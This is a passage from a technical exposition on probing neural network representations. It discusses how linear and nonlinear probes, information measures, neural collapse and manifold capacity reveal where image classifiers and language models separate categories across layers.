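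A second version, the variational code, directly counts the bits needed to encode the probe's weights. It gave similar results, with 85 and 470 kilobits in layer 1. The same regularity in the activations therefore seems to let a probe learn from few examples and remain simple. Code length grows with the number of labels, so it can only be compared between layers or models tested on the same examples.

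### Shortcuts in the network and the data

Some distinctions are easy to read from almost any network. Voita and Titov note that probe accuracy is often barely higher for a trained language model than for one with random weights. A random layer still tends to give different words different vectors, which is enough for many linguistic tasks. Probing an untrained copy shows how much of the accuracy comes from training rather than from the network's design and input. The amount depends on the task. In image experiments by Sorscher and colleagues, for example, the untrained network did little better than chance.

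Datasets contain shortcuts too, especially when researchers generate sentences from templates. Suppose a set of true and false statements uses ten templates, and 90% of the statements from five templates are true while 90% from the other five are false. A probe that only recognizes the template will be right 90% of the time on held-out statements. Holding out whole templates and balancing the labels within each removes this advantage. Researchers can do the same with sources, authors and cameras. Such a split is also a first, mild test of whether the probe works on other data.

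Sometimes researchers can measure the shortcut and control for it. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (Carmichael, 2026) studies linear probes for token loss, which is high when a language model gave a low probability to the actual next word. Such a probe might detect likely mistakes, or it might only track the model's confidence (the probability of its top choice), which is available from the output without a probe.

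Carmichael used a partial rank correlation. This ranks the tokens by probe score, loss and each control variable, subtracts what the controls predict from the probe score and loss rankings, and correlates what remains. The controls in the second row are confidence and the length of the activation vector. The third row adds entropy, which measures how widely the model spreads its probability over possible words.

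| Controls | GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.514 | 0.650 |
| Confidence and activation length | 0.289 | 0.240 |
| Confidence, activation length and entropy | 0.211 | 0.103 |

Across 14 models, the two standard controls removed 60.3% of the correlation on average (range 43.8% to 75.8%). Confidence accounted for nearly all of this reduction.

The correlation that remains in GPT-2 after accounting for confidence is not due to chance. It is 0.292, while probes trained on shuffled labels averaged 0.014 over ten shuffles. But the original correlation of 0.514 would have passed this test too, because shuffling the labels also breaks their link with confidence. Confidence had to be measured to find how much of the correlation it explained.

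It is less clear whether the remaining correlation reflects anything beyond the model's output. Adding entropy to the controls reduced the correlation in Qwen 2.5 7B to 0.103, below the 0.15 that Carmichael treats as the limit of detection under the standard controls. In GPT-2, Carmichael also controlled for the predictions of a small network trained on the final layer, and a correlation of 0.140 remained, though a stronger predictor might reduce it further.

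Other targets overlap much less with the obvious alternative. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that the probabilities of the answer's tokens explained only 4.9% of the variance in the confidence a model states in words. The study predicts stated confidence from these probabilities alone, then from the probabilities and activations together, and attributes only the improvement to the activations.

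### Why later layers can be easier to read

A later layer as a whole cannot hold more information about the category than an earlier layer, even when a probe does better on the later one.

The mutual information between a category Y and a representation R is

I(Y; R) = H(Y) − H(Y | R),

where H(Y) is the uncertainty about the category in bits and H(Y | R) is the uncertainty that remains once R is known. It assumes an ideal observer who can use any pattern in R, however complicated. The data-processing inequality states that computing something from R can't increase this information. Each layer computes its activations from those of the layer before, so none can hold more information about the category than the input does.

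Pimentel and colleagues argue that if no two sentences produce exactly the same vectors, BERT's vectors hold exactly as much information about grammar as the sentence itself, because one could in principle recover the sentence from them. We would then learn only about the language from a perfect probe, and nothing about BERT.

However, the inequality applies to all of a layer's token vectors together, and a probe usually takes only one as input. The vector at the last position of a prompt initially represents only the last token, and attention then moves information into it from earlier tokens. Information about the category can therefore increase with depth at a single position.

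Real probes also fall far short of an ideal observer. Pimentel and colleagues trained the best probes they could in eleven languages and compared BERT with fastText, which gives each word a fixed vector. They argue that BERT's vectors hold at least as much information as fastText's, but in Turkish the probes left 0.36 bits of uncertainty about a word's part of speech with BERT and 0.23 with fastText. With 37,769 training words, the fastText vectors were easier for the probes to use. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that researchers need a rigorous way to measure how easy information is to extract.

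They mention one possible candidate, from Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*. Usable information replaces the ideal observer with a specified family of predictors, V:

I_V(R → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R).

H_V(Y | R) is the lowest average log loss, in bits, that any predictor in V can reach using R, and H_V(Y) is the lowest that any can reach without R. If V contains every possible function, the difference H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | R) is ordinary mutual information. If V contains only linear predictors, a linear probe estimates this difference. *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* (2026) points out that, in the linear case, a representation can have high total information about a label but low usable information because it encodes the label nonlinearly.

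Unlike mutual information, usable information can increase through computation. *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) illustrates this with encryption, where decrypting a text makes its content usable again without adding to it. In the earlier example of the disc and the ring, if the two categories are equally common, the coordinates x and y contain 1 bit about the category, but a linear predictor can use none of it. If the next layer computes x² + y², a single threshold on that number separates the disc from the ring, so the linearly usable information rises from 0 to 1 bit while the mutual information stays at 1 bit.

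### When a linear probe fails

A linear probe may perform at chance because the activations hold no information about the category, or because they hold it in a nonlinear form, as with the disc and ring. The information may also be at another layer or token, or the pooling may have averaged it away.

The probe may also have had too little training data. Carmichael tested a small Qwen model with 896 coordinates per layer. The partial correlation stayed near 0.15 with up to about 400,000 training tokens, then rose to 0.215 with 540,000 and 0.248 with 900,000. Repeated runs on the smallest training set had a standard deviation of 0.005, so the low result looked precise.

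Unsuitable training data, like scarce training data, can make a probe score poorly. In Qwen 2.5 3B, a linear probe trained on web text scored −0.02 on web text, while one trained on Wikipedia articles scored 0.19 on web text. The first probe therefore missed a useful linear direction. Carmichael suspects that the training labels computed from web text were too noisy.

If a nonlinear probe succeeds where a well-trained linear probe fails, the information is present in a nonlinear form. If both fail, nonlinearity is a less likely explanation for the failure. Carmichael compared the two in models with low scores, including Llama 3.2 3B, where a tuned nonlinear probe raised the score only from 0.088 to 0.102. Across ten models, linear and nonlinear probes with matched settings were equivalent to within 0.03. Once tuned, the nonlinear probe gained more than 0.03 in eight of eleven comparisons,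 so it found some additional structure.

A flexible probe may be accurate because it has learned the task itself. Hewitt and Liang point out that, if a representation preserves its input, a sufficiently expressive probe with enough data can learn any task from it. For example, a network's later layers can serve as a probe on an early layer. They classify images as well as the whole network does, because they are the rest of the network. Their accuracy would show that the early layer had kept the information needed to separate the classes, but not that it had already separated them.

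## At which layers do image classifiers separate their classes?

In most image classifiers that researchers have probed layer by layer, the classes become gradually easier to separate with depth and are most separable near the output. It is less clear how much the last layers contribute, because class clusters can keep tightening after a linear probe's accuracy levels off.

### A probe on every layer

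Alain and Bengio fitted one linear probe to each of the 16 blocks of layers in a pretrained ResNet-50, which sorts photographs into ImageNet's 1,000 categories. The blocks are grouped into four stages, and each block adds its output to its input. Before fitting each probe, Alain and Bengio averaged each channel over the image grid.

| Position of the probe | Numbers per image | Error on held-out images |
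|---|---|---|
| Input | 3 | 99% |
| Block 3 (end of stage 1) | 256 | 88% |
| Block 7 (end of stage 2) | 512 | 76% |
| Block 13 (end of stage 3) | 1,024 | 51% |
| Block 16 (end of stage 4) | 2,048 | 31% |

The error fell at every block except the eighth, where it rose by one percentage point. Later probes receive more numbers per image, but this can't explain the whole trend, because the error also fell from 77% to 51% within stage 3, where the number of channels is constant. The averaging puts the earliest probes at a disadvantage. It reduces the input to the average red, green and blue of a photograph, so the 99% error there is weak evidence of how separable the pixels are.

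The same trend appeared in Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier. The probes used 1,000 randomly chosen features per layer, a quarter of the features in the smallest layer and about 0.2% of those in the largest.

Some of the improvement with depth doesn't depend on training. In a small network for handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset), the probe error fell from 8% to 2% across layers whose weights were still random. Most of that drop came from the first ReLU, an operation that replaces negative values with zero. Depth doesn't guarantee improvement either. Alain and Bengio built a digit classifier with 128 layers and a shortcut around the first half. The network learned the task, but the probes showed that no useful signal passed through the first half.

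Alain and Bengio attribute the trend to how these networks are trained. Because the final layer is a linear classifier, training directly pushes the last activations to be linearly separable, and any separability in earlier layers is a by-product. This explains the high separability at the output, but not such a regular rise across the earlier layers, which Alain and Bengio found surprising.

On simple images, class separation may increase steadily with depth even without labels. *How deep is deep enough?* (2018) examined deep belief networks, which learn to model images without labels. On MNIST, a measure that compares the spread within classes with the distance between them kept improving for tens of layers.

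Because separability rises gradually, there is no single layer at which the classes separate. One can define the onset layer as the first layer where separability passes a preset threshold, but this layer depends heavily on the threshold. In ResNet-50, probe accuracy first exceeds 10% at block 2 and 50% at block 14.

### The law of data separation

He and Su (2022), in *A Law of Data Separation in Deep Learning*, claim that the improvement follows a simple rule. Their measure, separation fuzziness, is

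D = Tr(S_w S_b⁺),

where S_w is the within-class covariance and S_b is the covariance of the class centroids around the overall mean. The symbol ⁺ stands for an inverse restricted to the directions in which the centroids differ, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries. Low values mean good separation.

For two equally common classes, D is 4 divided by Fisher's criterion along the line joining the centroids. D is 0.75 in the earlier eight-point example and 0.11 in the 2,880-dimension example. Unlike the separability ratio, D is unaffected by scatter in directions along which the centroids don't differ.

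The law states that every layer multiplies D by about the same factor ρ, so that after ℓ layers

D(ℓ) ≈ ρ^ℓ D(0).

He and Su first tested this on networks with 4, 8 and 20 layers, trained on small pictures of clothing (Fashion-MNIST). The correlation between the logarithm of D and the layer number was between −0.997 and −1 for all nine combinations of depth and training method. In one 20-layer network, ρ was 0.818, so D halved about every three and a half layers.

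Equal decreases in log D don't produce equal gains in accuracy. If two classes are normally distributed with the same covariance, a nearest-centroid classifier has accuracy Φ(1/√D). For example, if D starts at 4 and is multiplied by He and Su's factor of 0.818 at each layer, accuracy rises by about 22 percentage points over the first ten layers and about 9 over the next ten.

| Layers passed | D | Nearest-centroid accuracy |
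|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.00 | 69.1% |
| 5 | 1.46 | 79.6% |
| 10 | 0.54 | 91.4% |
| 15 | 0.20 | 98.8% |
| 19 | 0.09 | 99.96% |

The last four layers reduce D by more than half but add only 1.2 percentage points of accuracy, so they would appear to do very little in a plot of accuracy alone.

He and Su report that the law appears only late in training, once the network fits its training data almost perfectly. Before training, D may rise with depth. The law also fails without batch normalization, a step that rescales each coordinate using its mean and variance over a batch of examples. In residual networks such as ResNet, the law holds from block to block but not from layer to layer. It doesn't appear to hold for the language model BERT, perhaps because BERT's layers build features of tokens rather than whole sentences.

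The law concerns training examples, so it doesn't guarantee good performance on new ones. In one comparison, He and Su trained two networks to about the same training accuracy. The one that followed the law reached 23.85% accuracy on test images, and the other reached 19.67%. But they also found networks that perform well without following the law.

According to *Spring block theory of feature learning in deep neural networks*, the layers may contribute equally to separating the classes, or the shallow or deep layers may contribute more, depending on the amount of noise in training and the degree of nonlinearity.

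Researchers only partly understand why the factor should be constant. He and Su argue that linear maps leave D roughly unchanged, so they expect nonlinearity to be essential. However, *The Law of Parsimony in Gradient Descent for Learning Deep Linear Networks* (Yaras, Wang and colleagues, 2023) derives progressive separation in networks with only linear layers, assuming orthogonal input data. *Understanding Deep Representation Learning via Layerwise Feature Compression and Discrimination* (2023) likewise finds that within-class scatter shrinks geometrically in such networks, though it uses a different measure from He and Su's.

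A linear layer can reduce D by shrinking directions in which the classes scatter widely. In the eight-point example, a linear map that makes the scatter equal in every direction lowers D from 0.75 to 0.52. The map is invertible, so the best linear probe does equally well before and after it. A steady fall in D therefore means that the centroids are becoming a better guide to the class, but it doesn't necessarily mean that linear separability is improving.

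### Neural collapse

If D were zero, every example would sit on its class centroid. Papyan, Han and Donoho (2020), in *Prevalence of Neural Collapse during the terminal phase of deep learning training*, found that the penultimate activations of image classifiers approach this state when training continues after the network has stopped making mistakes on its training images. They trained 480 models across three architectures and seven datasets, and described the end state by four properties. Let μ_c be the centroid of class c, μ the average of all C centroids, h an activation, and w_c and b_c the final layer's weights and constant for class c.

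- **The scatter vanishes.** The within-class covariance Σ approaches zero.
- **The centroids spread out evenly.** The vectors μ_c − μ become equally long, and the cosine between any two approaches −1/(C − 1). This is the widest arrangement possible. Three classes form an equilateral triangle, while for ten classes the cosine is −0.11, an angle of about 96 degrees.
- **The classifier lines up with the centroids.** The weights w_c become proportional to μ_c − μ.
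- **The nearest centroid decides.** The class with the highest score w_c·h + b_c is the one whose centroid is closest to h.

Papyan and colleagues prove that the first two properties imply the others, given that the final layer is the best linear classifier for its activations. The last step of the proof is short. The squared distance from h to a centroid is

‖h − μ_c‖² = ‖h − μ‖² − 2(h − μ)·(μ_c − μ) + ‖μ_c − μ‖².

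The first term on the right doesn't depend on the class, and the last is the same for all classes because the centroids are equally far from μ. Only the middle term can differ between classes, so the closest centroid is the one with the largest inner product (h − μ)·(μ_c − μ). The final layer ranks the classes by the same inner product once its weights are proportional to the centered centroids.

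The measures that often disagreed in earlier examples all agree in this limit. With no scatter within a class, replacing one example with another from the same class leaves the activations unchanged, so they are perfectly stable. If the class centroids are distinct, the classes are also perfectly separable, and a trained linear probe classifies no better than choosing the nearest centroid.

This agreement applies to the training images, and real networks only approach it. At the end of training, one DenseNet correctly classified at least 99.6% of its ImageNet training images but only 62.4% of test images. Continuing to train past the first epoch without training errors raised test accuracy in 18 of the 21 combinations of network and dataset, with a median gain of 0.35 percentage points. It lowered accuracy in the other three, including by 2.7 points for that DenseNet. AIhub's *Investigating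 neural collapse in deep classification networks* (2022), an interview about follow-up work by the same researchers, mentions that test images also collapse, but much more slowly.

*Representations and generalization in artificial and brain neural networks* goes further, concluding that measurements of deep networks' feature layers don't support neural collapse. The disagreement is probably smaller than it sounds, because Papyan and colleagues measured training images in networks they had deliberately trained for a long time. Many widely used models stop training earlier or learn without labels. In DINOv3, for example, Avidan and colleagues found that the typical deviation from a class centroid was between 0.4 and 4.3 times the centroid's length. Collapse also concerns only the classes a network was trained on. Unfamiliar classes, such as the rangoli patterns that Ponde and colleagues studied,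 may stay widely scattered.

### Centroid classifiers from corrupted images

A network can also learn to compare inputs with class averages because its training images are too corrupted to support a more complex method. Tahmassebpur, Bhuiyan and colleagues (2026), in *Neural networks become centroid classifiers when trained on heavily corrupted inputs*, replaced each pixel of the training images with random noise with probability p, kept the labels correct, and tested the networks on clean images. At p = 0.8, a person can hardly recognize the training images, but accuracy was still about 70% or higher on three ten-class datasets.

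They explain this with a calculation for extremely wide networks. At p = 1 the training images are pure noise and nothing distinguishes one from another except its label. When p is slightly lower, each image contains a faint trace of the original. To a first approximation, the trained network's score for a class adds up the overlaps between a test image and these traces. The noise largely averages out over many images, which leaves the rule

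choose the class with the largest x·(x̄_c − x̄),

where x is the test image, x̄_c is the average clean training image of class c, and x̄ is the average of all of them. This is a nearest-centroid rule if the centered averages are equally long. The network's depth and activation function affect the size of the scores but not the form of the rule.

The strength of the class signal relative to the noise grows as (1 − p)² d N/C, where p is the fraction of corruption, d is the number of pixels and N/C is the number of training images per class. Raising the corruption from 90% to 95% halves the surviving signal, so the network needs four times as many images to compensate. Tahmassebpur and colleagues tested the dependence on N and d in networks with 2,048 units per layer and measured a slope of 1.03 on logarithmic axes, close to the predicted slope of 1. The rule matched the average outputs almost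 exactly at 97% corruption, but the networks departed noticeably from it below about 90%.

The centroids here are averages of pixels, whereas those in neural collapse are averages of penultimate-layer activations. If a network follows the pixel rule, its final decision could be computed directly from the input. In neural collapse, the earlier layers first bring the representations of each class's images together, so choosing the nearest centroid can be accurate even for classes whose pixel averages are poor templates.

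### Radius, dimension and capacity

Neural collapse reduces each class to a point, but in most layers a class occupies an extended region. Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2018), in *Classification and Geometry of General Perceptual Manifolds*, developed a theory of how the shape of these regions limits linear separation. They call the set of activations for one object or category its manifold. Suppose a layer has N coordinates and contains P manifolds, each randomly labeled + or −. The capacity is the largest ratio P/N for which a linear boundary usually exists with every + manifold entirely on one side and every − manifold entirely on the other.

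If each manifold is a single point, the capacity is 2, in line with Cover's count of labelings. Extended manifolds have a lower capacity. At the opposite extreme, suppose that each one extends without limit in D directions. A boundary can avoid cutting through it only if the weights w are perpendicular to all D of them. For P manifolds this rules out PD directions and leaves N − PD, in which each manifold is just a point. The capacity for points then gives P = 2(N − PD), or

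P/N = 2/(1 + 2D).

With D = 10 this is 0.095, about one-twentieth of the capacity for points.

Real manifolds have a finite size. For balls with radius R, measured relative to the length of the centroid, the theory gives approximately

P/N ≈ (1 + R²)/(1 + R²D),

provided that D is large and R is neither very small nor very large. The next table applies this to invented values in a layer with 2,048 coordinates.

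| Radius R | Dimension D | Capacity P/N | Number of manifolds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 40 | 0.036 | 73 |
| 1.0 | 40 | 0.049 | 100 |
| 1.5 | 20 | 0.071 | 145 |
| 1.0 | 20 | 0.095 | 195 |

For manifolds that aren't balls, Chung and colleagues define an effective radius and dimension that emphasize the points constraining the boundary. These can differ from the total variance and variance-based dimension used in the theory of prototypes.

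Cohen, Chung, Lee and Sompolinsky (2020) applied the theory to image classifiers in *Separability and geometry of object manifolds in deep neural networks*. Capacity rose along the layers, while the manifolds' radius and dimension fell and their centroids became less correlated, three changes that make separation easier.

Capacity is a stricter and more general test than classification accuracy. It requires a boundary that separates arbitrary groupings of the categories, such as cats and trucks from dogs and ships, without cutting through any manifold. Avidan and colleagues point out that current models are usually judged on a different task, choosing one class among many with some errors allowed. A rise in capacity therefore explains why linear classification becomes easier with depth, but it doesn't predict a particular model's accuracy.

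### Layers that add little accuracy

In *The Tunnel Effect*, Masarczyk and colleagues (2023) argue that sufficiently deep image classifiers split into two parts. The first layers make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, which they call the tunnel, compress the representation and have little effect on accuracy. The tunnel forms early in training, and its length depends on the network's capacity relative to the difficulty of the task.

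This is compatible with the law of data separation. In the invented example with ρ = 0.818, the scatter keeps shrinking by the same factor after accuracy has almost stopped rising. This also fits the results for ResNet-50. That network has only 16 blocks for 1,000 categories, and its last three blocks still reduced the probe error from 51% to 31%. He and Su found signs of excess depth on easier tasks. The best depth, judged by the final value of D, was 6 layers for MNIST, 10 for Fashion-MNIST and 12 for CIFAR-10, a dataset of small color photographs in ten classes.

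Masarczyk and colleagues found that the tunnel degrades performance on images from outside the training distribution. Neural collapse is an extreme example of how this can happen. If every photograph of a cat has the same activation, no probe can recover the cat's breed or pose from that layer, although an earlier layer may contain both. When choosing features for a new task, it therefore helps to compare several layers on that task, because the layer that best separates the original classes may be a poor choice.

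### Peaks in the density of activations

Another approach looks for clusters without using the labels. *An unsupervised tour through the hidden pathways of deep neural networks* estimates how densely the activations are packed around each image from the distances to its nearest neighbors. It then finds the peaks in this density and assigns the images to them, ignoring peaks that could be due to chance.

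In ResNet-152, a deeper version of ResNet-50, the peaks appear late and abruptly. At layer 34 the density has a single peak. By layer 97 it has two, one for animals and one for objects. Peaks for individual classes appear only around layer 140.

Linear probes seem able to detect a good deal of class information before the classes form clusters. Layer 34 of ResNet-152 is the end of the second of its four stages. At the end of the second stage of ResNet-50, which also has four, Alain and Bengio's probe classified 24% of images correctly, when chance is 0.1%. The comparison is only rough because the networks differ in depth. In the 2,880-dimension example, too, a probe could detect more than distances could.

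Conversely, the layers of a tunnel can change the clusters while probe accuracy stays level. Once a boundary separates the classes, pulling each class closer to its centroid sharpens the peaks but can improve probe accuracy only slightly.

Hierarchical clustering of the peaks in ResNet-152's output also recovers semantic relationships between categories. This would be impossible under complete neural collapse, because every pair of class centroids would be equally far apart. The network therefore separates its classes well without having fully collapsed.

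Peaks appear abruptly and late in only some image models. In a vision transformer trained on the same categories, they form more gradually and appear by the middle of the network. Image GPT, which learns to generate images without labels, never develops peaks that match the ImageNet categories, but images of the same class are still close neighbors in its middle layers. The classes are easiest to find in these layers, probably because the last layers have to predict parts of an image rather than a label.

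## At which layers do language models separate categories?

The layer at which language models best separate categories varies across studies. In some, categories become easier to separate until the last layers. In others, they are easiest to separate near the middle, and in one small model they were easiest to separate at the first layer. Some of this variation comes from the kind of category, and some from which tokens researchers record and how they measure separation.

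### Why the last layer may not be the best

Training pushes an image classifier to separate the same classes that researchers usually probe. A language model is trained to predict the next token, so training pushes it to separate texts that are likely to continue differently. The categories researchers probe in a language model affect its training only if they help predict the next token.

To predict the next token, the model rescales the last layer's vector h and scores each token v in the vocabulary by the inner product u_v·h, where u_v is the token's row in the unembedding matrix. Two texts with the same likely continuation should therefore produce similar scores, even if one is an idiom and the other is literal. Two idioms may produce quite different scores, because different words may be likely to follow them.

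Preparing the next token can affect a category in two ways. Take the 2,880-dimension example again, with centroids 6 apart and noise of variance 1 in every direction, and suppose that late layers add variation that depends only on the next token. If this variation has a total variance of 8,640 and is perpendicular to the line between the centroids, the spread-normalized distance halves, from 0.11 to 0.06, but the best linear probe is still right 99.9% of the time. If the variation lies along the line, a variance of only 8 triples the standard deviation of the scores, and accuracy falls to 84%. (A probe could recover some of the loss if other directions also carried information about the next token, because it could subtract that information.)

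Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025), in *Layer by Layer*, give the broadest evidence that middle layers can do better than the last. They compared layers on 32 text-embedding tasks, which use one vector per text for purposes such as classification or search, and found that intermediate layers consistently provided stronger features. They tested both transformers and state-space models, the family that includes Mamba. They described each layer using measures of information, geometry, and invariance to changes in the input, which is a form of stability. They explain the advantage of middle layers as a balance between compressing the input and preserving its useful signal. Some categories may still be easiest to separate at the last layer.

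Henry tested a more specific explanation, that preparing the next token disturbs a category more when the words associated with the concept have similar rows in the unembedding matrix. In a companion analysis of 28 models and 17 concepts, spread-normalized distance fell by about 15% on average between its last peak and the last layer. Some fall is guaranteed, because a peak is by definition higher than what follows it. The size of the fall correlated only weakly with the similarity of the rows (0.17 across 182 measurements, which were not independent).

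### Five kinds of category

Several recent studies have examined how language models separate categories at every layer. *Large Language Models Encode Semantics and Alignment in Linearly Separable Representations* (Saglam, Kassianik and colleagues, 2025) compared scientific abstracts from six fields. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (Aiersilan, 2026) compared correct and incorrect answers to questions. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Cognitive Complexity in LLMs via Linear Probing* (Raimondi and Gabbrielli, 2026) used Bloom's taxonomy, which sorts educational tasks into six levels, from remembering a fact to creating something new. *StateSwap* compared two framings of the same multiple-choice questions, and Bollepally and colleagues compared idiomatic with conventional sentences.

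| Categories | Model | Vector | Measure | Result by depth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scientific fields (Saglam and colleagues) | 11 models with 12 to 48 layers | Last token | Linear classifier, 15 pairs of fields | Accuracy rises toward the last layers |
| Correct and incorrect answers (Aiersilan) | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Last token of the answer | Linear probe | AUROC peaks at 0.914 at layer 13 |
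| Bloom's levels (Raimondi and Gabbrielli) | Llama-3.1-8B, 32 layers | Last token | Linear probe, six classes | Accuracy reaches 90% at layer 4 and stays high |
| Framing of a question (*StateSwap*) | Qwen-2.5-7B, 28 layers | An added last token | Paired effect size | Strongest region is layers 11 to 20 |
| Idiomatic and conventional (Bollepally and colleagues) | Llama-3.2-1B, 16 layers | Average of tokens | Linear probe, 15 coordinates | 97.5% accuracy at layers 12 to 16 |
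| Idiomatic and conventional (Bollepally and colleagues) | Gemma-3-1B, 26 layers | Average of tokens | Linear probe, 15 coordinates | 85% accuracy at layer 0, near chance at the end |

The studies of scientific fields, answers and Bloom's levels all tested Llama-3.1-8B, and separation varied across its layers differently in each. The comparison is rough because the studies used different measures and versions of the model, but it shows that architecture alone doesn't determine where categories separate.

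Saglam and colleagues used up to 20,000 abstracts from each scientific field. For each pair of fields, they fitted a support vector machine, a linear classifier that looks for the boundary with the widest margin. Most pairs were perfectly separable in the last layers, and the usual exception was computer science and electrical engineering. Saglam and colleagues attribute the increase in separability with depth to the requirement that a linear map be able to turn the last layer's vectors into token scores. The same requirement could make the last layer worse at separating other categories. A paper's field probably affects which words come next more than the label "idiomatic" does, which would explain why fields remain separable.

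They tested whether a separating boundary exists, so they appear to have measured accuracy on the same abstracts they used to fit it. They excluded two fields with fewer than 4,000 abstracts because coordinates would outnumber examples in some models. But for the widest model, with 5,120 coordinates, Cover's count implies that half of all labelings of 10,242 abstracts are still separable, so the number of coordinates alone could have raised accuracy for pairs of smaller fields. The same effect complicates their finding that larger models in a family separate the fields better, because larger models usually have more coordinates. It is less likely to explain the rise with depth, since every layer of a model has the same number of coordinates.

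Accuracy didn't rise smoothly in every model. In the Gemma 2 models, some layers attend to the whole text and others only to nearby tokens. Accuracy zigzagged, dipping at the layers that attend locally. It zigzagged in the Mistral models too. Saglam and colleagues attribute this to attention heads that share keys and values, but the sharing is the same in every layer, so it doesn't readily explain an alternating pattern.

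**Correct and incorrect answers.** Aiersilan gave each model a question followed by an answer from a benchmark, and trained probes to predict whether the answer was correct. This doesn't test whether the model would have invented a false answer itself. On TruthfulQA, whose wrong answers imitate common human errors, the best linear probe for Llama-3.1-8B had an AUROC of 0.914 at layer 13, and a nonlinear probe did equally well at layer 14. The linear probe peaked at 0.904 at layer 16 of 32 in Mistral-7B and at 0.915 at layer 19 of 28 in Qwen2.5-7B.

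The title's reference to middle layers fits Llama and Mistral better than Qwen. Across the three natural-language benchmarks, Llama and Mistral peaked between 41% and 56% of the way through the network, and Qwen peaked between 68% and 89%. The exact layers are uncertain. Each test set had 80 answers, which gives an AUROC near 0.91 a standard error of about 0.03, and Aiersilan appears to have chosen the best layer using the same test scores. Averaging three runs reduces the error only somewhat.

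*StateSwap* used two framings of each prompt, one telling the model to choose the correct options and the other telling it to choose the incorrect ones. It then recorded the vector of a new, untrained token at the end of the prompt. Because this token is the same in both framings, its vector contains information about the framing only after attention adds it. In plots of the leading principal components for Qwen-2.5-7B, the framings largely overlapped at layer 1, were clearly separated at layer 11, and were less distinct at layer 27.

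Such plots can hide small, consistent differences, but effect sizes computed from groups of coordinates also peaked in intermediate layers. These effect sizes compare two versions of the same question, which removes the variation between questions that affects an ordinary probe. *StateSwap* also describes the separation in GLM-4-9B as intermediate, although the layers it selected for that model, 21 to 40, include the last one.

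Bollepally and colleagues probed two small models for idioms. Accuracy rose sharply with depth in Llama-3.2-1B and then stayed high, but it generally declined in Gemma-3-1B. The researchers suggest that Gemma's later layers encode the category nonlinearly, but they tested only linear probes on 15 of the model's 1,152 coordinates. The information may instead be in the other 1,137. They chose coordinates by their PCA loadings, which favors those with high variance, such as rogue dimensions. The chosen coordinates could therefore become less informative with depth even if the full vector did not.

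### Distances that grow with vector length

The distance between two categories often grows through the network for reasons unrelated to the categories. Suppose every layer adds a vector of length 1 to the residual stream, orthogonal to all the earlier ones. After ℓ layers, the added part has length √ℓ. If the vectors added for two inputs are also orthogonal to each other, the distance between the inputs grows as √(2ℓ), so it doubles between layers 4 and 16. This happens whether the inputs are meaningful sentences or strings of random tokens.

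*Metric Choice Determines Semantic Geometry in LLM Hidden States*, a 2026 study, found that Euclidean distances between prompts in real models generally increased with depth, mainly because the vectors became longer. This happened for meaningful, unrelated and random-token prompts alike. Centered cosine distance, which ignores length, revealed differences between topics.

This result weakens one of the arguments in Raimondi and Gabbrielli's study of Bloom's levels. They measured the raw distance between the centroids of neighboring levels in Llama-3.1-8B. The distances were small in the first layers and grew sharply from about layer 5. They present this as evidence, independent of any probe, of where the levels begin to separate. But the distances could also grow because the vectors get longer. The distances also don't quite match the probe results, because probe accuracy had already reached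 90% at layer 4, while the distances were still small.

In Gemma-3-1B, the raw distance between the centroids of idiomatic and conventional sentences grew until layer 25, while probe accuracy tended to fall. Bollepally and colleagues infer from this that the category may remain in a form that a linear probe can't read. A simpler possibility is that the distance between the centroids and the scatter around them both grew with vector length. The distance dropped sharply at the last layer. If they recorded this layer after the model's final rescaling step, as is common, the drop may be only a change of scale.

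Dividing the distance between class centroids by the within-class spread avoids this problem. Aiersilan computed this ratio for Llama-3.1-8B on TruthfulQA. It rose through the early layers and leveled off near the layer where the probe's AUROC peaked.

### Words, tokens and pooling

A probe can do well at the first layers by recognizing words. In the study by Bollepally and colleagues, layer 0 is the input layer, where each token has a fixed vector regardless of context. Averaging these vectors discards nearly all information about word order, yet the probe for Gemma-3-1B classified 34 of 40 sentences correctly. The idiomatic and conventional sentences therefore seem to use recognizably different words, and the result doesn't show that the model represents figurative meaning at that layer.

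Bloom's levels have similar cues. Even at the earliest layers, the probe's accuracy was well above the 16.7% expected by chance, which Raimondi and Gabbrielli attribute to wording. Most of its errors confused neighboring levels, such as "remember" and "understand", as one might expect if it had learned an order of difficulty. But it also confused "apply" with "create", which are not neighbors but are both often phrased as instructions. Instructions tend to end in a full stop and questions in a question mark, so a last-token probe may detect the difference at the earliest layers if the prompts keep their punctuation.

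Raimondi and Gabbrielli report that the models' representations capture more than baselines based on surface text do. However, their 1,128 questions come from two sources, a set of students' computer-science queries and a set of multiple-choice questions. Although the levels are balanced overall, a probe could use the source as a shortcut if the two sets contain different proportions of each level.

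Removing words tests the influence of vocabulary more directly. Saglam and colleagues masked the rarest words in the abstracts, then progressively more common ones. Computer science and electrical engineering stopped being separable at a masking threshold of 10%, but most other pairs stayed highly separable up to 50% or 60%. These results, from the last layers of two models, suggest that the separation there doesn't depend on a few technical terms. They don't show what a probe uses at the first layers, where simple word recognition is more likely.

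Surface cues may also explain some very high scores for separating correct from incorrect answers. On HaluEval, where other language models had written the incorrect answers, Aiersilan's probes reached AUROCs of 0.997 or more. The entropy of first-layer attention, which measures how widely the last token's attention is spread, also separated the two kinds of answer, with an AUROC of 0.866 to 0.941. Aiersilan suggests that attention focuses on the relevant evidence when the answer is supported. But entropy also tends to increase with the number of tokens, so the incorrect answers could have produced the same result just by being longer.

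The choice of token can change the apparent depth at which categories separate. Suppose a single word near the start of a sentence reveals the category. An average over all tokens includes that word at layer 0, but the last token can reflect it only after attention has moved the information, so the average would separate the categories at an earlier layer. Its peak accuracy could also be lower. If the category shifts one of 16 tokens by 6 units and every token has independent noise of variance 1, the two categories' averages differ by 6/16, with a standard deviation of 1/4. A probe on the average is then Φ(0.75), or 77%, accurate, compared with 99.9% for a probe on the informative token.

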